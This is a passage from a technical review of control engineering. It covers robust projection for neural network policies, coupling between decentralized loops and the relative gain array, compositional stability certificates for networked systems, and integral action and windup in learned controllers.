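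Small omissions from the model can also matter. The plant $\dot y = -y+u$ is passive and stays stable at any proportional gain. If the pump and the sensor each add a one-second lag, the loop becomes unstable at gains above 8. A monotone network can have slopes of any size, so training may exceed that limit without violating the design rules.

### Projecting onto stabilising actions

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, leave the network unrestricted and correct its output. Their main class of plants is

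$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Gw, \qquad \|w\| \le \|Cx + Du\| ,$$

where the matrices are known and $w$ can be anything within the bound. It may represent a disturbance or the error in a linear approximation. Robust control software first computes a linear controller $u=Kx$ and a Lyapunov function $V = x^\top Px$ that falls at a rate of at least $\alpha V$ for every allowed $w$. (In this subsection, $G$ and $P$ are matrices.) The network may then choose any action that achieves the same rate. When $D=0$, the allowed actions at a state $x$ satisfy

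$$2x^\top PB\,u \;\le\; -x^\top(2PA+\alpha P)x - 2\,\|G^\top Px\|\,\|Cx\| .$$

Write this as $\eta^\top u \le \zeta$. If the network proposes $\hat u$, the nearest allowed action is

$$u = \hat u - \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\eta^\top\hat u-\zeta}{\eta^\top\eta}\Big)\,\eta ,$$

so an acceptable proposal passes through unchanged. The linear controller's action always satisfies the inequality, so an allowed action exists at every state. The correction is a single ReLU operation, and training can compute gradients through it. Safety filters based on barrier functions use the same kind of projection with a different inequality.

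Each state imposes only one inequality, however many inputs the plant has. With two pumps, the inequality restricts one combination of the voltages and leaves the other free, so the network can differ greatly from the linear rule. But it cannot use a manoeuvre that temporarily raises this particular $V$, even one that would stabilise the plant.

The table compares average quadratic costs, where lower is better. Each cell gives the cost under ordinary conditions, then the cost under a disturbance that Donti and colleagues designed to be as damaging as the bound allows.

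| Simulated plant | Unrestricted PPO | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random plant, $D=0$ | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random plant, $D\ne0$ | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart and pole | 7.2 / 172 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 138 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

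Under ordinary conditions, PPO performed only slightly worse with the projection and still beat the robust linear controller on every plant. Performance fell more when training used a known model, where the projection raised the average cost on the first plant from 16 to 69. Under the worst disturbances, the projected policies remained stable, but on the microgrid their cost was nine times that of the linear controller, since the guarantee covers convergence and does not limit cost.

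For nonlinear plants such as the quadrotor, the bound on $w$ holds only in a box around the target. Donti and colleagues therefore chose starting states inside a sublevel set of $V$ that fits in the box, so that trajectories stay there. If a disturbance pushes the plant out of the box, or the real uncertainty exceeds the bound, $V$ may rise and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof also assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. For $\dot x = x+u+w$ with $|w|\le0.2|x|$, $V=x^2$ and $\alpha=1$, the rule for positive $x$ is $u\le-1.7x$. This sets a minimum push towards zero but no maximum. If the controller updates its action only every 0.01 seconds, a policy with a gain above about 200 satisfies the inequality at each update but overshoots zero by more each time, so the state diverges.

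## Why do loops that are stable alone oscillate together?

Engineers who regulate several variables often give each one its own controller. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, notes that the chemical industry often chooses simpler designs over multivariable controllers. Separate loops are easy to understand, and an operator can switch one off without redesigning the rest. But loops that are each stable alone can be unstable together because of *coupling*, the effect of one loop's action on the variables of the others.

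Suppose two people share control of a shower. One sets the total flow with the cold tap, and the other sets the temperature with the hot tap. The flow is too low, so the first person opens the cold tap, which cools the water. The second opens the hot tap to warm it, which raises the flow too far. The first then closes the cold tap, which makes the water too warm, so the second closes the hot tap and the flow is too low again. The cycle repeats even though each person is correcting a real error in the right direction.

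### Two signs, two failures

For a model of this, take two variables that respond to their inputs with time constant $T$, and give each an integral controller of gain $k>0$:

$$T\dot y = -y + Gu, \qquad \dot u = k(r-y), \qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\-2&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The cross-effects are twice as strong as the direct ones and have opposite signs, as in the shower. If only one loop runs and the other input stays fixed, deviations evolve as $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

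$$Ts^2+s+k=0 .$$

Both solutions have negative real parts for every $k>0$, so either loop alone is stable at any gain.

With both loops running, the eigenvalues of $G$, which are $1\pm2i$, take the place of the direct gain of 1:

$$s(Ts+1)+k(1\pm2i)=0 .$$

At the edge of instability $s$ is purely imaginary, $s=i\omega$. With the plus sign, the imaginary part of the equation gives $\omega=-2k$, and the real part gives $k=T\omega^2=4Tk^2$. The pair is therefore stable for $kT<1/4$ and unstable above that. At the threshold it oscillates at $2k$ radians per unit of time.

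At $kT=1/4$, each loop alone has a double root at $-1/(2T)$, which gives the fastest response possible without overshoot. An engineer who tuned each loop separately for that response would choose exactly the gain at which the pair starts to oscillate indefinitely. With a time constant of one minute, each cycle would take about 12.6 minutes. At twice that gain, a single loop overshoots by only 4%, but the joint oscillation grows by a factor of about 2.7 per cycle.

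The oscillation's frequency indicates that it comes from the cross-effects between the loops. If the variables responded instantly, these effects alone would form an undamped oscillator of frequency $2k$, like a mass on a spring, and each loop's direct action would damp it. The lag $T$ delays every correction, which counteracts the damping. A higher gain speeds up the oscillation, so the same lag covers more of each cycle.

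Now change one sign, so that $G$ has rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. Its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the second one gives

$$Ts^2+s-k=0,$$

which has a positive root for every $k>0$. The errors now grow steadily without oscillating. Suppose variable 1 is too low and variable 2 is too high by the same amount. The controllers raise $u_1$ and lower $u_2$ equally, but variable 1 responds to $u_1+2u_2$, so it falls further. Lowering the gain slows the divergence but cannot stop it.

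### The relative gain array

Edgar Bristol proposed a simple measure in 1966 that tells these cases apart. Suppose the other loop works perfectly and holds $y_2$ still. It must then set $u_2=-g_{21}u_1/g_{22}$, and the steady response of $y_1$ to $u_1$ becomes

$$g_{11}-\frac{g_{12}g_{21}}{g_{22}} .$$

The *relative gain* $\lambda_{11}$ is the original gain $g_{11}$ divided by this new one. For any number of loops, the *relative gain array* (RGA) collects these ratios for every pair of input and output. Mikael Johansson (2013), in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, gives the general formula, which multiplies $G$ entry by entry with the transpose of its inverse:

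$$\Lambda = G\circ(G^{-1})^\top, \qquad\text{and for two loops}\quad \lambda_{11}=\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{g_{12}g_{21}}{g_{11}g_{22}}} .$$

Every row and column adds up to 1, and a change of units leaves the array as it is. For the two plants above,

$$\Lambda_{\text{opposite signs}}=\begin{bmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.8&0.2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{same signs}}=\begin{bmatrix}-\tfrac13&\tfrac43\\[2pt]\tfrac43&-\tfrac13\end{bmatrix}.$$

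If the two cross-coupling gains have opposite signs, closing the second loop multiplies the gain of the first by five. If they have the same sign, closing it changes the first loop's gain from 1 to −3, so the first controller pushes its variable in the wrong direction.

*Pairing* means deciding which input controls which output. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook chapter *Introduction to Multivariable Control* (2005) recommends pairs for which the array is close to the identity matrix at frequencies near the speed of the closed loop, and advises against pairs with a negative entry at steady state. For two loops, an entry of 1 means that $g_{12}g_{21}=0$, so at least one cross-effect is missing and a disturbance cannot travel from one loop to the other and back.

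The rule about negative entries follows from a sign. Give the two loops integral gains $k_1$ and $k_2$. The constant term of the joint characteristic polynomial is $k_1k_2\det G$, with or without proportional terms, and the leading coefficient is $T^2$. Joint stability requires the two to have the same sign, so $k_1k_2\det G>0$. Each loop is stable alone only if $k_1g_{11}>0$ and $k_2g_{22}>0$. All three conditions together imply

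$$\frac{g_{11}g_{22}}{\det G}=\lambda_{11}>0 .$$

If $\lambda_{11}$ is negative, either the pair is unstable or at least one loop is unstable alone. The second case is dangerous because the plant may run well for months until an operator switches a loop to manual or an actuator saturates. The argument also covers separate neural networks that each accumulate their own error, because a smooth network acts like a linear controller near the set point. No training method can therefore find weights that make each loop stable alone and the pair stable together.

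The argument applies only to plants that are stable without control. For unstable plants, Hovd and Skogestad found in *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants* that a pairing with a negative entry is sometimes preferable.

### Four ways to weaken the interaction

Engineers can re-pair the variables, run the loops at very different speeds, cancel the coupling, or use one controller for all the variables. The table shows the first three applied to the two example plants. The limits follow from the same characteristic equations.

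| | Cross-effects with opposite signs | Cross-effects with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairing, equal gains | Stable for $kT<0.25$ | Never stable |
| Original pairing, loop 1 ten times as fast | Stable until loop 1 reaches $kT\approx2.8$ | Never stable |
| Inputs swapped, equal gains | Stable for $kT<2$ | Stable at every gain |
| Exact cancellation of the steady coupling | Stable at every gain | Stable at every gain |

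Swapping the inputs gives each controller the input that affects its variable most. If the signs are opposite, one controller also has to reverse its direction. Swapping is usually the easiest remedy because it only requires rewiring.

When one loop is much faster, it holds its variable nearly constant while the slower loop acts. The slower loop then acts through the closed-loop gain described by the RGA. With opposite signs that gain is 5, and the slower loop remains stable if it acts gently enough. With equal signs the gain is −3, so separating the speeds does not help.

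To cancel the coupling, an engineer can add a *decoupler*, which computes $u=G^{-1}w$, where each controller sets one entry of $w$. At steady state, each $w_i$ then moves only $y_i$. The decoupler needs accurate gains, because the gain matrix $G$ becomes singular if one entry $g_{ij}$ changes by the fraction $-1/\lambda_{ij}$. If each tank valve sends 51% of its water to the lower tank, $\lambda_{11}$ is about 13, so an 8% error in one gain can make the decoupler useless.

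A single controller that receives all the errors and sets all the inputs can include a decoupler, and a neural network can learn one. Some restricted networks cannot, though. For the plant with opposite signs, the exact decoupler is

$$G^{-1}=\frac15\begin{bmatrix}1&-2\\2&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the monotone networks of Cui and colleagues, whose slopes must form a symmetric matrix, exclude it.

### Tuning the four tanks

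For the tanks, Wafi and Widjiantoro give the relative gain in terms of the valve splits alone:

$$\lambda_{11}=\frac{\gamma_1\gamma_2}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2-1}.$$

The relative gain is 1.4 at the easier of the two valve settings compared earlier and −0.64 at the harder one. Because it is negative at the harder setting, pump 1 should control tank 2 and pump 2 should control tank 1 there.

*Numbers Beat Words* tests tuning methods on the PC-Gym version of the tanks, where each pump sends most of its water to the upper tank on the other side. The measured relative gain between each pump and the tank on its own side is −0.06, so the benchmark uses the crossed pairing, with two PI controllers and four gains to tune. The objective to minimize is the accumulated tracking error plus 0.75 times the total pump movement.

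| Method | Cost | Tracking error | Pump movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 |
| Each loop tuned separately | 28.6 | 21.7 | 9.3 |
| Language model without process knowledge | 29.7 | 23.9 | 7.8 |
| Language model told about the coupling | 16.9 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| The same, followed by local search | 12.0 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, followed by local search | 11.1 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

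Tuning each loop separately gave a slightly smaller tracking error than no control but a worse score, mainly because the pumps moved so much. The unaided language model's controller oscillated and drove both pumps to their limits.

The method with the lowest cost, Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, is more than twenty years old. It starts from one recorded experiment in which both pumps move. The engineer chooses how fast each closed loop should respond, and the method calculates which set points would have produced the recorded levels if the loops had responded at that speed. Subtracting the recorded levels from these set points gives an error at each moment, and a least-squares fit finds the PI gains that best reproduce the recorded pump voltages from these errors. With the best choice of speed, the fit alone gave a cost of 14.2. A local search over all four gains then lowered the cost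 to 11.1 in all ten repetitions.

The resulting controller still consists of two separate loops, with similar proportional gains of about 34 and 38. Since separate loops can control this plant well, the failure in the second row of the table came from tuning them separately.

The study also withdraws its earlier claim that the language model worked out, by reasoning alone from the coupling data, that one loop should dominate. The prompt had contained a sample answer in which one proportional gain was 25 times the other. When the researchers replaced it with a sample that had equal gains, and removed a hint about dominance, the ratio in the model's answers fell from between 20 and 29 to between 1 and 4. The average cost improved from 16.9 to 13.9, so the original sample had been leading the model to a worse controller.

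Their use of the RGA is less convincing. They attribute the failure of separate tuning to the entry of −0.06, but they used the crossed pairing, whose entry is 1.06, which is almost ideal. One likely reason for the failure is that the array changes with frequency. The upper tanks smooth out fast changes in the water that crosses over, so the crossed pairing is good for slow control and poor for fast control. The plant's right-half-plane zero adds to the difficulty. The steady-state array shows neither effect because both are dynamic.

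The same objection applies to using the array to predict which plants are hard to tune. *Numbers Beat Words* compares four plants and finds that local search from ordinary starting gains fails more often as the diagonal entry moves away from 1. But the two hardest plants had entries of 1.04 and 1.06 for the pairings in use, closer to 1 than the 1.88 of a reactor that was easy to tune.

A static decoupler also performed poorly. With $G^{-1}$ in front of the PI controllers, local search reached a cost below 13 from only one of ten starting points. The decoupler cancels the coupling at steady state but leaves the delay through the upper tanks.

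### One learner per loop

Controllers that learn separately face the same problem as controllers tuned separately, with the added complication that each one's plant includes the others' policies. If loop 1 learns while loop 2 is off, it learns from a gain of $g_{11}$. When loop 2 is switched on, the gain becomes $g_{11}/\lambda_{11}$, and the policy that was best before may be far too aggressive or act in the wrong direction.

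Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning can converge in each loop regardless of the coupling. Their algorithm, decentralized excitable integral reinforcement learning (dEIRL), starts in each loop $j$ with a linear controller that stabilises that loop in isolation. It then repeats two steps. From recorded data it estimates a matrix $P_j$ that gives the future quadratic cost of the current controller, and from $P_j$ it computes a better controller,

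$$K_j \leftarrow R_j^{-1}B_{jj}^\top P_j ,$$

where $B_{jj}$ describes how the loop's input affects its own state and $R_j$ is the weight on control effort. If the data are varied enough, the sequence converges to the best linear controller for the isolated loop, and every controller in the sequence stabilises that isolated loop.

The theorem holds despite coupling because the algorithm uses a model of how the other loops affect loop $j$ to remove those effects from the data. The corrected data describe the loop as it would behave alone, so the theorem proves nothing about the joint system. For example, suppose that, to remove offsets, we add an accumulated error to each loop of the plant with equal signs. For any positive cost weights, dEIRL would converge to a controller with positive integral gain in each loop. By the sign argument above, the two controllers together would then make the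 plant diverge.

Wallace and Si test the joint system only in simulation, on a hypersonic aircraft flying at Mach 15. One loop controls its speed with the throttle, and the other controls its flight-path angle with the elevator. Splitting the problem reduced the condition number, which measures how sensitive the calculation is to errors in the data, from about 880,000 to 123 in one loop and 4,800 in the other. With a 25% error in the modelled lift, learning cut the settling time of the flight-path angle from 16.8 seconds to 10.3, close to the 10.0 of the best separate controllers. However, the coupling is weak and the two loops differ in speed by a factor of ten, so this aircraft already has one of the remedies described above.

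Yao, Han and Yin (2024), in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, address the stability of the joint system directly. Each subsystem has its own policy and its own Lyapunov function $L^i$, and the learners exchange single numbers during training. The stability condition applies to the sum $L=\sum_i L^i$, so one subsystem may get worse for a while if the others improve by more. Yao, Han and Yin designed the method for plants without a known model and tested it on a simulated process with two reactors and a separator.

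The theorem's main condition is hard to use as evidence, though. It requires $L$ to fall on average over the long-run distribution of states by at least a fixed multiple of the average cost. That distribution doesn't change from one step to the next, so the average of $L$ doesn't either. The condition can therefore hold only if the average cost is zero, which is the theorem's conclusion. A finite set of recorded runs can suggest that the average cost is zero but cannot establish it.

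### Small-gain proofs

A proof for the joint system has to limit how much each subsystem disturbs the others. The usual tool is *input-to-state stability* (ISS). A subsystem with state $x$ and disturbance $d$ has this property if

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|,t)+\mu\Big(\sup_{s\le t}\|d(s)\|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero with time and $\mu$ increases from $\mu(0)=0$. The effect of the starting state dies out, and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation.

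In a coupled plant, $d$ includes the neighbours' states. Suppose a deviation in subsystem 2 eventually causes one at most $a$ times as large in subsystem 1, and a deviation in subsystem 1 causes one at most $b$ times as large in subsystem 2. A disturbance that travels once around the loop is then multiplied by at most $ab$. If $ab<1$ (the *small-gain condition*), the disturbance dies out, by the same argument that limited the learned part's gain under a wrong model.

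Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, turn it into a condition that neural networks can learn. Each subsystem $i$ has a policy that uses only its own state and a Lyapunov function $V_i(x_i)$. There must be a factor $\chi<1$ and a rate $\alpha>0$ such that

$$V_i \ge \chi\max_{j}V_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \dot V_i\le-\alpha V_i ,$$

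where $j$ runs over the neighbours of $i$. (Their theorem allows more general functions in place of $\chi$.) To see why this is enough, look at the subsystem with the largest $V_i$ at any moment. No neighbour has a larger value, so the left side is true and its $V_i$ must fall. The maximum over all subsystems therefore keeps falling until every subsystem reaches its target.

Because each condition involves only a subsystem and its neighbours, a certificate for a small network can also apply to a large one if every subsystem in the large network has a counterpart in the small one with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 5 trucks and on 4 drones, then applied them without further training to a line of 100 trucks and a formation of 100 drones. The tracking error was up to 75% lower than with reinforcement learning. They estimate that training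 one central controller for the 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours. The advantage was less consistent in the small systems, and a reinforcement learning method with a single learned Lyapunov function scored higher on a network of five microgrids.

These results show good control, but they do not prove stability. Zhang and colleagues trained the functions on sampled states without verifying them, and call them only candidate Lyapunov functions. The training loss cannot show whether the functions are valid either. It sums two penalties, one for $V_i\ge\chi\max_jV_j$ being true and one for $V_i$ failing to fall. The subsystem with the largest $V_i$ always incurs the first penalty, so away from the target the loss stays above zero even if every $V_i$ falls whenever its inequality holds.

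### Verified certificates for larger networks

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing check. It also aims for a stronger property, *string stability*, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one agent to the next. In a line of cars without string stability, one driver's light braking grows into a traffic jam further back.

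Their condition, in discrete time, is

$$V_i(x_{i,k+1}) \le \sum_j\gamma_{ij}V_j(x_{j,k})+\psi\|d_{i,k}\|, \qquad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}\le1-\varepsilon ,$$

where the sums include subsystem $i$ and its neighbours. Let $V$ be the largest of the $V_i$. Replacing every $V_j$ on the right with $V$ gives $V(k+1)\le(1-\varepsilon)V(k)+\psi\|d\|$, and repeating this step gives

$$V(k)\le(1-\varepsilon)^kV(0)+\frac{\psi}{\varepsilon}\max\|d\| .$$

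The number of agents does not appear in the bound, so a longer line of cars has the same guarantee.

Training rescales the learned weights $\gamma_{ij}$ so that each row sums to $1-\varepsilon$. The small-gain condition then holds automatically, so a learner-verifier loop like those described earlier only has to prove the inequality for $V_i$. When many agents have identical dynamics, policies and neighbourhoods, it only has to check one of them.

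Checking only representative agents cut the checking time for 10 vehicles from 138 seconds to 41. For 50 vehicles, checking representatives took 47 seconds. The whole procedure, including training, took about 18 minutes, whereas training and checking every agent separately did not finish within four hours. Checking representatives also worked for 20 drones and for 50 microgrid inverters.

Zhou and colleagues then simulated a lead vehicle whose speed oscillated once every 15 seconds, and measured the factor by which the disturbance changed between neighbouring vehicles. A factor above 1 means that the disturbance grew.

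| Policy | Oscillation of 4 m/s | Oscillation of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original reinforcement learning policy | 1.001 | 4.606 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.995 | 1.116 |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The original policy looks almost acceptable in the milder test but fails badly in the stronger one. Even a factor of 1.116, if it applied at every vehicle, would triple a disturbance over ten vehicles.

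The verifier checks the inequality only in a bounded region, so the proof covers only trajectories that stay there. The method also replaces the true dynamics with a learned model and subtracts a margin $\delta>0$ from the right side of the inequality to cover the model's error. At the target with no disturbance, the right side equals $-\delta$, but $V_i$ can never be negative, so the condition as printed fails there. A valid proof therefore has to leave out a neighbourhood of the target, as most of the verified proofs described earlier do. The size of $\delta$ depends on a bound on how sharply the true dynamics can change, and Zhou and colleagues assume this bound is known.

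### Why these proofs reject stable systems

Small-gain proofs use the size of each cross-effect and ignore its sign. The two plants at the start of this section show what this costs. When the controllers are slow compared with $T$, the errors of the plant with opposite signs obey

$$\dot e_1=-k(e_1+2e_2), \qquad \dot e_2=-k(e_2-2e_1).$$

An error in either loop can cause one twice as large in the other, so the gain around both loops is $2\times2=4$ and the small-gain condition fails. The system is still stable, because the cross terms cancel in the derivative of $V=e_1^2+e_2^2$, leaving $\dot V=-2kV$. The plant with equal signs has the same gain of 4 but diverges. A test based only on the sizes of the gains cannot distinguish these plants, so it must reject both.

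The proof by Zhou and colleagues is also conservative because it replaces every $V_j$ with the largest one. This amounts to assuming that all neighbours are at their worst at the same moment and all push in the harmful direction. As the number of neighbours of a subsystem grows, this becomes less likely and the condition excludes more good policies.

For two slow integral loops, the factor for a full round is

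$$\left|\frac{g_{12}g_{21}}{g_{11}g_{22}}\right|=\left|1-\frac{1}{\lambda_{11}}\right| ,$$

which is below 1 exactly when $\lambda_{11}>1/2$. Re-pairing can therefore make a proof possible. Swapping the inputs in either example plant reduces the factor from 4 to 1/4. In the tanks, the better pairing gives about 0.29 at the easier valve setting and 0.39 at the harder one, so a small-gain proof for slow controllers looks feasible at both. Faster controllers would need bounds that include the upper tanks' lag. When no pairing brings the factor below 1, a proof needs a Lyapunov function for the whole plant, which can use the signs but requires a check over all the states at once.

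## What happens to integral action and windup when the policy is learned?

A stable closed loop can still settle at the wrong value. The integral term of a PI controller removes this offset, but it causes windup when an actuator reaches its limit. Whether a trained policy can remove the offset without windup depends mainly on how the accumulated error enters the loop.

### Why a policy without memory leaves an offset

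Add a constant disturbance $w$ to the one-neuron loop that served earlier as an example of a stability proof:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k - \tanh x_k + w .$$

The loop settles where $\tanh x - 0.2x = w$. For $w=0.1$ this gives $x\approx0.126$, so the loop is stable but does not reach its target of zero.

A larger network cannot remove the offset for every $w$. To hold $x$ at zero, the policy must output $-w$, but a policy without memory has only one output at $x=0$. Training can fit that output to one disturbance, but the offset returns when the disturbance changes. Adding a window of recent measurements doesn't help, because they are all zero when the system rests at the target, whatever $w$ is. A network that also receives its previous action could keep outputting $-w$, but only if it repeated that action exactly whenever the errors were zero, and training would reproduce this rule only approximately.

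An integrator follows the rule by construction. Let

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.1x_k, \qquad u_k = -\tanh x_k - z_k .$$

The memory $z$ changes until $x=0$, at which point it equals $w$. The linearised loop has eigenvalues of about 0.85 and 0.35, so small deviations die out. If the plant's growth factor or the strength of its input changes, $x$ still settles at zero as long as the loop remains stable.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s that some such memory is unavoidable. Under the *internal model principle*, exact regulation of an uncertain linear plant requires the controller to contain a model of the outside signal (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025, *Regulation without calibration*). For constant set points and disturbances, the model is an integrator, and the controller needs one for each regulated variable. An integrator can hold any constant, so it needs no calibration,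 but to cancel a sine wave exactly, the controller needs an oscillator tuned to the wave's exact frequency.

### What remains true for nonlinear plants

The argument about resting points does not use linearity. If an integrator accumulates the true error, the loop can come to rest only where that error is zero. This holds for any plant and for any network that acts alongside the integrator. A weaker statement holds even if the loop never comes to rest. With $\dot s = e$,

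$$\frac1T\int_0^T e(t)\,dt = \frac{s(T)-s(0)}{T},$$

so the average error tends to zero whenever $s$ stays bounded. A tank level that cycles around its set point satisfies this, so engineers still have to prove separately that the loop settles.

Signals that vary over time are harder, because a nonlinear plant turns a sine wave into a mixture of many frequencies. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) shows that, for a class of nonlinear plants, linear oscillators in the controller still remove their own frequencies from the remaining error, even if the plant changes. According to the same paper, a controller that achieves exact regulation always exists for a class of plants with one input and one output, provided the model is exact. For some very simple plants, however, no smooth controller with a finite memory keeps the error at zero under every small continuous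 change in the model. *"Class-Type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2018) cites a conjecture that this is true in general, so its goal is instead an error that eventually stays below some small $\epsilon$. A smooth recurrent network also has a finite memory, so the negative result applies to it however it is trained.

### Integral action in trained policies

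The simplest way to reduce steady-state error is to change the reward while keeping the policy's structure the same. A quadratic reward barely penalises small errors: the penalty for an error of 1% of the range is a ten-thousandth of the penalty for an error that spans the whole range. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) added a penalty on the accumulated error and trained a simulated car to follow another at a set distance. The final spacing error fell from 27 cm to less than 1 cm. Penalising the absolute error instead reduced it to 0.3 cm but made the acceleration change abruptly.

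The car's policy still has no memory. It could come this close because the car in front drove at constant speed, so the correct final acceleration was always zero. By the argument above, a steady headwind or slope would cause an offset again.

Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, put a memory into the loop. They doubled the number of network outputs and applied

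$$u_k = u_{k,P} + T_I\sum_{i=0}^{k}u_{i,I},$$

where the network computes $u_{k,P}$ for immediate use and $u_{k,I}$ for a running sum. An extra penalty early in training discouraged large values of either. The table shows results from two simulated tasks, holding the voltage of a power inverter and the current in an electric motor. The score is the average square root of the settled error, as a fraction of its limit.

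| Task | Ordinary policy | With running sum | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter voltage | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor current | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The running sum cut the score by 48% on the inverter and 62% on the motor. The paper's figures, 52% and 38%, match the share of the score that remained. Because the score is a square root, the errors probably fell further, by roughly 73% and 85%.

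On the motor, the PI controller left almost no error, while the learned policy still had a clear offset. This is probably because the policy's running sum stops changing when the network's second output is zero, and nothing forces that output to be zero when the error is zero. A designer could ensure this by subtracting the network's output at zero error from its output at the actual error, much as Li and colleagues fixed the equilibrium of their policies.

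The extra memory also made training less consistent. The table compares the best of 550 trained policies of each kind, but the median policy for the motor was slightly worse with the running sum than without it.

### The drone that kept its offset

In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) tested integral action on a real aircraft. Their network controlled the roll and pitch of a small drone by moving two flaps on its wings. They trained it in simulation, using the equivalent of three minutes of flight, and flew it over two days in Norway, the second in strong gusts. It followed changing commands about as well as a standard autopilot with an integral term, but it consistently settled to one side of the commanded angles.

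The network had received an accumulated error as an input, and in simulation it had learned to use it. The accumulation was leaky:

$$I_t = 0.99\,I_{t-1} + e_t .$$

A leak keeps the memory bounded, but it also rules out exact regulation. At rest $I=100e$, so the memory can hold a nonzero value only while some error remains. With the same leak, the integrator in the one-neuron example would reduce the offset from 0.126 to about 0.009.

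The offset persisted when Bøhn and colleagues removed the leak, so the leak was not the whole explanation. They also tried a slower leak, different rewards, disturbances during training, and an integrator outside the network with learned gains. Some of these changes reduced the offset, but none eliminated it. A pure integrator grows for as long as an offset lasts, so if the aircraft settles, the network's output must have stopped responding to the integrator. Bøhn and colleagues suspect that the larger errors in real flight pushed the network's $\tanh$ functions into their flat regions. The offset with the separate integrator is harder to explain, but that integrator may have leaked too, or its gain may have been too small to remove the error within a manoeuvre.

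Song and colleagues' peg-holding policy also received the accumulated error as an input, but it drifted off in some runs, so an integral input alone isn't enough. When the error is zero, changes in the integral must be able to bring the network's output to whatever action the plant needs, and they must move the output in the right direction. Cui and colleagues' neural PI controllers ensure the correct direction by making the integral term monotone.

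Estimating the offset and shifting the drone's commanded angles by the same amount did fully compensate for the error in a test flight. An integrator outside the policy could make this adjustment automatically, and a theorem described below covers that arrangement.

### Windup in one loop

Measure a tank's level as a fraction of the highest level its pump can maintain, and suppose that it responds with a time constant of one minute:

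$$\dot y = -y+u, \qquad 0\le u\le1 .$$

A PI controller computes the command $v = e+s$, where $e=r-y$ and $\dot s=e$, and the pump delivers the nearest value it can. The level starts at its set point of 0.5. An operator then raises the set point to 1.5, which the level cannot reach, and returns it to 0.5 after ten minutes.

While the pump runs at full power, the command changes at the rate

$$\dot v = -\dot y+e = -(1-y)+(1.5-y) = 0.5 .$$

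The command starts at 1.5 and reaches 6.5 after ten minutes, although the pump cannot deliver more than 1. When the set point returns to 0.5, the command drops only to 5.5 and then falls by 0.5 a minute. The pump therefore runs at full power for another nine minutes, with the level at about twice its set point, an effect called *windup*.

*Clamping* stops the accumulation while the pump is at its limit. In the example, $s$ stays at 0.5. After the set point returns, the level reaches 0.5 in about a minute, falls 0.07 below it and then settles.

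*Back-calculation* subtracts the undeliverable part of the command from the integrator's input:

$$\dot s = e + K_{aw}\big(\mathrm{sat}(v)-v\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sat}(v)$ is what the pump delivers. With $K_{aw}=1$, the command stays at 1.5 throughout the ten minutes. It drops to 0.5 as soon as the set point returns, and the level then settles without undershoot.

Another option is to limit the integral term itself. In this tank, a limit of 1 works as well as back-calculation. Sarhadi (2026), in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, mentions typical limits of 50% to 80% of the actuator's capacity. A limit of 80% would leave an offset here at every set point above 0.8, because the integral term has to supply the whole input at zero error.

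Most of the support for these simple schemes comes from practice. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (Lavretsky, 2025) notes that many of them may have no formal basis despite their success in industry. Newer methods add a second dynamic system, derived from the plant's model, that corrects both the command and the measurements. These methods have stability proofs, but many require a plant that is stable without control. No anti-windup scheme can remove the limit, described earlier, on which states of an unstable plant are recoverable.

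Lavretsky's method for stable linear plants with several inputs applies the smallest correction to the integrators that satisfies a barrier condition on the command. Lavretsky shows separately that the loop is stable while its inputs are saturated and while they are not. A system that switches between two stable modes can still diverge, so a full proof would also have to cover the switching.

Actuators are also limited in how fast they can move. Sarhadi cites accounts that link such limits to the crashes of several fighter aircraft. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle with limits of both kinds, every controller became unstable when it ignored them. Two simple controllers, each with one anti-windup gain, performed about as well as an optimising controller that accounted for the limits.

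Engineers can also train the anti-windup gain. In *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) treated a PID controller (a PI controller with an added term for the error's rate of change) as a network whose four weights are the three usual gains and a back-calculation gain. The back-calculation gain receives no gradient unless the actuator saturates during training, so they occasionally doubled the usual set point to force saturation. Similarly, a larger network cannot learn to recover from saturation if its training data contain none.

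### Saturation with several variables

With more than one variable, saturation also changes the direction of the action. Take the gain matrix

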